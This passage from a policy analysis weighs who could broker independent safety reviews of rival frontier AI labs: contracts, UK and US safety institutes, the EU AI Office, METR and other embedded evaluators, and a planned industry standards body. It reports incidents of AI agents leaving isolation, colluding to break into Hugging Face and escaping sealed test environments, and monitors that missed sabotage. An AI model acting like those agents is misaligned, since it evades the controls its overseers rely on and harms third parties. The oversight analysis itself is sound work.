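A broker's strongest formal tool is the contract that the labs sign before the review, because no police or regulator enforces the broker's decisions. The contract can oblige a lab to pay into a deposit, correct a false claim about the review, return a rival's files and accept publication of the verdict. If the lab refuses, an arbitrator can order it to comply and a court can enforce the award. US courts set aside such awards only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator who exceeded their powers. An expert's determination is usually harder to enforce, because the winner may have to sue for breach of contract.

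The contract should not give the broker control over release dates, because that would raise the same antitrust problems as an agreed delay. Lab A can therefore lose its case about deception and still start selling the model the next day, but it can't tell customers that the reviewers confirmed the 5% figure.

Publication shows the ruling to people who have power over the lab, including customers, investors and governments. CERT/CC relies almost entirely on publication, which works best when the ruling is specific. A bank considering Lab B's product can act on a statement that the lab's monitor missed 30 of 100 acts of sabotage, but not on a general finding of "areas for improvement".

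The broker could cut off a lab's access by refusing to review its next model or by no longer sending it the shared tests. This can hurt a lab that expects to need the broker again. The threat is weak against a lab that has just received a harsh verdict and would be glad to avoid another, unless its rivals have good reports and people would notice that it has none.

Insurance is the least developed of the four. In the 1890s, fire insurers in Chicago backed the testing body that became Underwriters Laboratories, because faulty wiring was costing them money. An insurer could likewise charge more, or refuse to pay some claims, if a lab ignored a ruling. But insurers set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has little loss history. The largest labs may also be rich enough to go without insurance, and no policy could pay for a catastrophe.

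Labs may ignore rulings that would seriously set them back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision. A lab that keeps this much discretion under its own rules may not let an outsider bind it more tightly.

The Fable 5 case supports the objection in one respect. According to the official who spoke to Axios, Anthropic refused the administration's request to withdraw the model and complied only with a legal order. Anthropic later blocked a technique that it considered minor, but by then it needed the government to lift the controls. Its cooperation is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a broker without such power.

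There is better evidence that labs would accept less demanding rulings. OpenAI and Anthropic both published unflattering results about their own models in 2025, and neither publicly disputed the other's findings. Medtronic handed over its trial data and could not stop two teams from reporting that its product had little or no advantage. Software companies routinely work to CERT/CC's deadlines. All these companies accepted scrutiny or publicity, but nobody ordered them to stop selling anything.

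Labs would therefore probably accept a broker's rulings on facts, severity and disclosure dates, particularly if they signed the terms before they knew the result. They are unlikely to give up a profitable release on a broker's advice, and stopping one would probably take a public authority with statutory powers.

Even a modest ruling needs someone inside the lab to receive it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the median developer 0% on having a dedicated risk executive, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. The review terms could require each lab to name a senior person who must answer rulings in writing within ten working days. The broker would then publish each answer next to the ruling, or a note that none had arrived.

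## Government safety institutes as brokers

A public authority could hold statutory powers that a private broker lacks. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already test frontier models from competing labs, often before release, but neither can compel a lab to hand anything over.

### What the labs provide

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, according to its website. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release. AISI depends on the labs' goodwill for access, and only legislation could change that.

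The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, MeriTalk reported. The five labs include xAI, which is outside the Frontier Model Forum, but not Amazon or Meta. Under the newer agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

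The Trump administration has renegotiated the two older agreements to match its priorities. By late October 2026 it had also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two labs that chose a government broker would therefore need review terms that survive a change of policy.

In June 2026 President Trump added a second route with Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Federal agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for what the order calls covered frontier models. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, explains what a developer may do under it:

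- It can ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered.
- It can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property apply, along with limits on use and disclosure.
- It can work with the government to choose the partners who get early access.

Under President Trump's executive order, agencies set the threshold for a covered model through a classified process that measures its cyber capabilities. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

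Thirty days contain about 21 working days, which would be enough for the 20 days of testing in the hypothetical review of Lab A and Lab B, but not for the intake, planning and replies. The 30 days also start late. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, the policy commentator Dave Kasten calls the 30 days a reasonable compromise but points out that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about a month before the government knew of it.

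The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The law firm King & Spalding had expected at least part of the evaluation to happen out of public view because the benchmarking is classified. Dangerous test questions should stay secret, but the framework's terms could be public, as with the Forum's agreement.

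### The interruption of British access

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. It concerned models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5. A senior official defended the request to Politico, saying "they're American companies".

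Anthropic also stopped UK officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US had reversed its position after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Kelly writes that the September request to submit a model was the second Anthropic had declined in a month, so the interruption may have started earlier.

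A delay of a few weeks in receiving one lab's model could ruin a brokered review. If the US government let Lab A's model go to UK AISI but held back Lab B's, the reviewers could no longer treat the labs equally, even though neither lab had broken the terms. The labs and UK AISI could agree by contract how to handle this, for instance by publishing neither report until both models arrive, but the contract couldn't bind the US government.

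### One examination for rival models

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, each company chose its own tests, and the results were hard to combine. A government institute can run the same tests on every model.

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which only their developers control. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

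The closed labs would have struggled to produce a figure that others believed, because a short gap supports their calls for action against distillation and a long one helps them sell their products. UK AISI has no model in the comparison. It could also include developers that have signed no agreement, because nobody needs DeepSeek's permission to test a model it has already released. But the gap only describes relative ability in one field, and a lab could be months ahead on hacking and still have worse safeguards than its rivals.

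CAISI and the company Scale AI built DualChem, a common chemistry test described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts wrote its 600 dual-use questions, and Scale AI ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models. The models answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67%. They usually answered even when they had recognised a question as dual-use.

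Scale kept the questions private so that labs could not train on them. The choice of Scale as a partner is a weakness because Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. A broker comparing Meta's model with a rival's would need an organization other than Scale to run the test.

Using the same questions also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose Lab A's model answers 67% of 600 questions correctly and Lab B's answers 62%. If each lab used its own set of 600, even of equal difficulty, the margin of error on the five-point difference would be larger than the difference itself:

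margin, separate sets = 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33 ÷ 600 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 600) ≈ 5.4 points

With a common set, the examiner can ignore the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Suppose only Lab A's model is right on 10% of the questions and only Lab B's on 5%:

margin, same set = 1.96 × √((0.10 + 0.05 − 0.05²) ÷ 600) ≈ 3.1 points

In real tests, separate sets of questions would rarely be equally difficult, so the advantage of a common examiner is usually larger than this.

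### From models to safety arguments

A broker also has to judge evidence and arguments, and the institutes have less of a record of doing this. According to Anthropic, CAISI assessed the old and new safeguards of Fable 5, which goes beyond testing a bare model. Researchers at UK AISI study how automated alignment research can go wrong, so some of its staff have the expertise to read a safety case critically. Neither institute appears to have published a verdict on a lab's complete safety case, though either may have gone further in confidential advice.

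Neither institute appears to have ruled on a dispute between two labs. CAISI has a separate agreement with each developer, and the public summaries cover evaluation and research but include no procedure for when one lab disputes another's claim or rejects CAISI's own finding.

British politicians use "honest broker" to mean a mediator between governments rather than between labs. LBC reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham used the phrase at the United Nations to describe a British role in drawing up one set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri come a little closer to describing a broker for labs when they argue that UK AISI could be an honest broker in highly technical fields, because of its staff and because it belongs to neither AI superpower.

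### Money, staff and political independence

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, UK AISI, gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That ratio implies a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million. In October 2026 the UK government announced a further £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

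The earlier estimate of at least $2 million for a thorough review of two labs gives a sense of what these sums could buy:

reviews per year = annual budget ÷ cost of reviewing two labs = $10 million ÷ $2 million = 5

CAISI could afford at most five such reviews a year, and UK AISI about 40, if each stopped all its other work.

A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and have it license private auditors, Transformer reported in June. Later that month, the House science committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to establish CAISI in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate any authorised money in a separate decision.

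Both institutes compete with the labs for staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say UK AISI has recruited leading technical people despite paying less than private companies. CAISI has lost staff, and its leadership has been unstable. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent institute, has been acting director since.

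CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but even with more money, CAISI would be a worse broker than it is now if it took instructions on its verdicts.

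CAISI stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. This would be a serious defect in a broker, whose rulings depend on being public. UK AISI still publishes results, but as a directorate it answers to a minister and has no statutory protection.

### Clearances and disclosure law

Governments are well equipped to handle dangerous material. They can give reviewers security clearances, hold evidence in secure facilities and prosecute people who leak it. Classified benchmarking requires all of this, so at least some US testers must already work under these protections. A private broker might have to build the same protections from scratch before it could review a model that helps with pathogen design.

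Journalists and competitors are less likely to get labs' files from a public body through freedom-of-information laws than labs may fear. The UK's Freedom of Information Act covers UK AISI as part of a government department, but it exempts information supplied in confidence if disclosure would give the supplier grounds to sue. A separate exemption protects trade secrets and commercial interests, although officials have to weigh it against the public interest.

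The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers commercial information that a company customarily keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. A federal employee who discloses trade secrets without legal authority can also face prosecution.

These exemptions protect what a lab submits better than what the institute writes about it. An official's criticism of Lab B's monitor is not information that Lab B supplied, though passages that reveal Lab B's methods could still be exempt. The public might therefore eventually obtain part of an unfavourable review that the institute had chosen not to publish. Lab B would dislike that, but disclosure would also make it harder for ministers to suppress the findings.

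### The case for a government broker, and its difficulties

One argument for a public broker is that, unlike the Forum, neither institute depends on membership fees from the labs. Elected representatives can also demand explanations from the institutes, as members of Congress did over CAISI's missing publications, while no equivalent body can question the Forum.

A government may nevertheless have a stake in the companies. Transformer noted reports in June that senior US officials had discussed buying shares in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had raised the idea of giving some to the government. If the government acquired shares, CAISI would be reviewing companies that its own government partly owned.

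The UK has a milder version of the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic are giving a new British biosecurity lab up to twice as much in model credits as the government is providing in cash (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). The lab is separate from UK AISI, but the same government would suffer if either company took offence at an AISI ruling. Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. Such connections don't prove bias, and rules on disclosure and recusal can deal with many of them.

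National interest is harder to deal with. The US National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos for offensive cyber operations in June, although other officials treat that kind of ability as a danger. A government might want a model to keep an ability that a neutral reviewer would tell the lab to restrict. It might also judge a foreign lab more harshly than a domestic one. A Chinese developer would have little reason to send its research records to CAISI, and the September request suggests that the US government may not want American labs to send theirs abroad first.

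One reply is to have two institutes from different countries examine the same frozen model with the same plan and publish any disagreement. The institutes already share tools, since the US uses Inspect, UK AISI's free software for running evaluations. A joint review would make political interference by one government easier to notice. But it would not protect UK AISI from losing access, and both governments might be biased in favour of American labs over Chinese ones.

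Labs also fear that the government institutes reviewing their models will later regulate them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the June order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". The order's text rules out licensing, but a later president or Congress could introduce it, using what the testers had learned. In October a new federal AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). A lab might reasonably wonder whether a failed run it showed CAISI would count as a security incident.

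A legislature could ease this fear by barring the institute from sharing a lab's material with enforcement staff except in listed emergencies. This would write into law a separation like the one between NASA and the FAA. Without such a law, a lab has to trust current officials and their successors not to share its material.

The claim that frontier AI needs regulation is a good argument for having a regulator but a weaker one for giving the broker that job, though some people would use it to dismiss the labs' discomfort.

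### The EU AI Office

The European Union has gone furthest in giving a public body power over frontier models. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies with the Act when the documents the Office has received are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

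The Commission can request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If an evaluation reveals a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

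The AI Office therefore has a right to the material and a way to enforce a decision, both of which UK AISI and CAISI lack. It can examine a developer's model, safeguards and internal testing, so it could judge much of what a safety case contains. The Act also requires officials and appointed experts to protect trade secrets.

But the AI Office applies a law to one company at a time. If Lab A and Lab B disagree about whether a training method reduces deception, and neither has broken the Act, the AI Office has no duty to settle the dispute. Labs also plainly fear it as a regulator. It may be most useful to a brokered review as a last resort. A broker working under contract could establish the facts and judge how serious a problem is, and the AI Office could act if a lab ignored a problem serious enough to breach the law.

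### Australia's plan and the Paris Call

Australia intends to legislate as well. On 10 November 2026 its government announced that every frontier AI company operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of its models, report incidents rapidly and publish a safety framework, among other duties. A new regulator would enforce these rules with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The announcement came after an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website.

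The plan partly separates the examiner from the enforcer, although the two would work together. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, the government has not yet published a draft law, a start date or a threshold for which companies would be covered. It also has yet to explain how evaluators would get meaningful access to proprietary models while respecting commercial secrets, which is the problem a broker's review terms have to solve.

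A parliamentary committee recommended broader "limited use" protections, which restrict how authorities can use a company's voluntary disclosures against it. These protections resemble the immunity that encourages pilots to report to NASA. The prime minister's announcement did not mention the protections, but the government accepted a separate recommendation to explore similar ones for reports of incidents and vulnerabilities.

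One day earlier, France had secured a weaker commitment from a larger group. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. Companies agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when necessary, according to BetaKit. They also promised to publish non-sensitive results in a common format, Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported. If they do, readers could compare labs without reconciling two sets of tests.

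France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed the Paris Call. The ten companies that signed included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Amazon and xAI are not listed as signatories either, so only half of the Forum's member firms signed. The UK and Japan attended but are not listed as signatories. Burnham still offered UK AISI's expertise, according to *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026).

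The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was too weak. It sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews found no timetable or sanctions in the French government's announcement. Google has not signed the declaration, which remains open to more countries and companies. For now, it is useful mainly as a public promise that a broker could quote to a signatory that refused an independent test.

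### The five questions for public bodies

| Question | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the material? | The institute, if the lab agrees to provide it | CAISI, if the lab agrees; other agencies may also receive it under the June order | The Commission, which can demand it |
| On what terms? | Voluntary arrangements with individual labs | Separate agreements with five labs, and a voluntary federal framework | The AI Act, including its duty to protect trade secrets |
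| Who examines it? | The institute's staff | CAISI's staff, sometimes with partners such as Scale | Commission staff or independent experts they appoint |
| Who decides disagreements? | Nobody has authority over both labs | Nobody has authority over both labs | The Commission decides whether a company complied, subject to the EU courts |
| Who learns the result? | The lab and the UK government, and the public when the institute publishes | The lab and the US government; the public now learns little | The company and the Commission, and the public if the Commission publishes |

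## Private evaluators and an industry standards body as brokers

Private evaluators lack the legal powers of the EU AI Office, but they don't answer to a government and can work inside a lab for months. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, is the closest to a broker because several rival labs already trust it with unreleased models and internal records.

METR has run one exercise that resembles a brokered review. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and explained privately how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, METR published one report covering all the companies. But METR was assessing the risks from AI inside the companies and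 did not have to settle a dispute between two of them.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR took on a harder job when it investigated OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking a hacking test and supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to communicate and cooperated on the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what outsiders could learn about the incident.

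Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The two sides had agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part and whether they tried to hide what they did. OpenAI had asked for one of these questions, which was whether the design of the test contributed to the behaviour.

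| Subject | What METR could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' behaviour | Read their messages and reasoning | Question the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated |
| Completeness of the data | Trace messages back to the agents that wrote them | Search OpenAI's systems directly |
| Tampering with records | Look for altered transcripts | Rule out tampering that left no trace |
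| Causes in training | Nothing, because this was out of scope | Find out how the models learned to behave this way |
| OpenAI's safeguards and repairs | Nothing, because this was out of scope | Judge whether they were good enough |

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen that way cannot show how many agents saw the others' messages but took no part in the attack. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts on the third visit, some of them duplicates, from a search for any agent that had used the main message board. The terms of a brokered review should therefore specify how a lab selects its records as well as how many it provides.

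METR checked the new collection by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the collection covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 leaves some doubt even if it turns up no gaps:

largest share that could be missing = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

When all 100 checks succeed, the usual 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3%. At that limit, the reviewers would be unable to trace about 1,900 of roughly 63,000 messages.

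Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts themselves. Many were several million tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes). Even a transcript of one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, would take 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, all 1,300 would take 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work for one person.

METR therefore left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. These analysis agents missed a large amount of data in one early chart and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR found no case in which they lied but could not rule it out.

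OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and it said OpenAI had not. Readers can learn from such a statement whether to worry about missing passages without seeing their contents, but it does not allow an evaluator to overrule the lab.

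METR also admitted that its worry about discouraging labs from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. A broker that needs a lab's permission for its next review would be under the same pressure.

A fuller investigation would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and test whether the developer's fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

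### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting access to a lab's systems, close to an employee's. Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development also called for such evaluators, and Anthropic committed to hosting them. Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that METR had begun to receive employee-level access to its models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model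 architecture.

METR may also explain publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thought the removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of evaluator. Those at the lowest level, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only evaluator at the top level in October.

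METR has already read the full version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed the passages Anthropic had removed from the public version, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for removing them (METR, 2026). Lab B might accept a similar arrangement in a brokered review if the alternative were to show its own redacted passages to Lab A.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access better than its authority, because bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

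### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different task:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them or their successors under control (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
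- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It also plans to test OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site, reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

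The programme is narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. Apollo's access covers agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may talk only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

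Another rule covers what those employees reveal. If an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from office rumours, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of a true statement.

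*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, similarly complained to NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, according to HeadTopics' copy of the NPR story, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

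The difference in access matters if METR ever has to compare the two labs. It might find an embarrassing message at Anthropic that nobody thought to include in a formal record, but it would not see an equivalent message at OpenAI, so Anthropic would look worse because it had been more open. A broker would have to ask for the same access at both labs or compare only evidence available at both.

### Payment, capacity and reliance on one group

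An evaluator that refuses fees may still depend on a lab's generosity to finish its work. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which METR valued at about $400,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an entire basic audit would cost about the same amount. OpenAI also raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

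Other evaluators have closer business ties to the labs. Anthropic's test of independence rules out evaluators with equity in the company they are examining. But Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership dating from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Goodfire had reportedly turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, Mowshowitz notes. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company its client might want to buy is still an awkward choice of evaluator.

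METR has money of its own. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. At $2 million for a thorough review of two labs, that would pay for about 35 reviews if METR did nothing else. It would be harder to find people to carry them out. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident spent about 18 person-days at OpenAI. Apollo's six people will spend roughly 500 over four months:

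6 people × 17 weeks × 5 days = 510 person-days

A broker that wanted a six-person team at each of five labs would need 30 experienced evaluators, and the labs want to hire the same people.

Security is another burden. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But an organisation with confidential knowledge of several labs is an attractive target, which is another reason to keep material on the labs' own computers.

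METR was also investigating incidents at Anthropic in which Claude models had escaped from supposedly sealed test environments, so both labs were relying on it to explain their most serious failures. Working with both labs lets METR recognise a problem at one that it has already seen at the other. But if its methods miss a certain kind of problem, both labs may be falsely reassured.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes a comment by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He wrote that many safety groups privately agreed with a statement criticising Anthropic but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed it. He concluded that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured" the groups meant to hold it accountable. Hendrycks has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's rivals, and outsiders can't check his claim because he did not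 name the groups. METR's admission about its drafting decisions is firmer evidence that such pressure exists.

A broker could reduce it by drawing reviewers from several organisations, with Apollo leading one case and METR the next. Donors could also promise several years of funding, so that losing one lab's cooperation would not threaten anyone's salary.

### Confidentiality when the authorities ask

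Labs share secrets with an evaluator because it promises not to pass them on, but that promise has legal limits. The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI labs and would reportedly seek testimony from METR. California has also sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control, so METR's notes on that incident could interest lawyers in the case.

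A private contract does not normally override a valid subpoena, and evaluators have no general legal privilege like the one that protects a client's conversations with a lawyer. A lab might therefore tell an evaluator less if it expects the evaluator to become a witness, even if the evaluator never intended to help an investigator.

The review terms can limit how much of a lab's information the broker is forced to hand over. They could require the broker to tell the lab about any demand for its files, where the law allows, so that the lab can challenge the demand in court. They could also require the broker to delete working notes 90 days after a review. The broker would have to suspend deletion once it had reason to expect an investigation, because destroying evidence then could be a crime. The drawback of deletion is that nobody could later check how the reviewers reached their verdict.

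Pilots who report to NASA have a stronger guarantee. Only legislation or a formal agreement with the authorities could give labs something comparable.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body in July 2026. Two months later, OpenAI confirmed it was working on one with Anthropic and Google. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that makes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms.

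The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the three companies were going ahead with an AI safety group without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan writes that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

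The authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remained unspecified. It would do more than the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance but does not certify auditors. The two bodies could complement each other if the Forum's specialists drafted the tests and the authority checked that members used them. It is unclear whether the companies intend this, or whether CAISI would have any role now that the plan for federal oversight has stalled.

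As of December 2026, the authority is best regarded as a plan. OpenAI confirmed in September that work was in progress, and none of the three companies appears to have announced a launch, a charter or a chief executive since. One news aggregator has claimed that the authority formally launched, but the companies' statements don't support this.

Even if the plan succeeds, the authority's reported functions leave out much of a broker's work. Certifying auditors would help Lab A and Lab B find qualified reviewers, and the authority's standards could give them common tests. Someone would still have to receive both labs' files and rule on disputes over the findings.

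### What FINRA relies on

FINRA can discipline brokerage firms because it has legal backing that the labs' plan lacks. US law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so a firm that dislikes FINRA's rules can't leave and continue the same business. FINRA can fine or suspend members and bar individuals from the industry. It also runs an arbitration service that its members must use for most business disputes with one another.

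The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal regulator, oversees FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not exercise so much power without government review.

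FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so most of them could leave without seriously damaging its budget. If the three labs paid equal shares of the new authority's costs, each would provide a third:

share of income from one member = 1 ÷ 3 ≈ 33%

Under FINRA's rules, public representatives hold more board seats than industry representatives. The labs could copy this rule without waiting for Congress.

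Despite FINRA's legal support, both it and the SEC failed to expose Bernard Madoff's fraud before it collapsed in 2008. Madoff's brokerage firm was a FINRA member, but the fraud took place in his investment advisory business, which was outside FINRA's jurisdiction. An AI authority that examined only models on sale would have a similar gap, because it would not cover internal models such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack.

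### What the nuclear industry's peer reviews rely on

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is closer to a brokered review, because people from one company help examine another company's plant. US nuclear operators founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A team of INPO staff and engineers from other operators visits each plant roughly every two years, watches its workers on the job and grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

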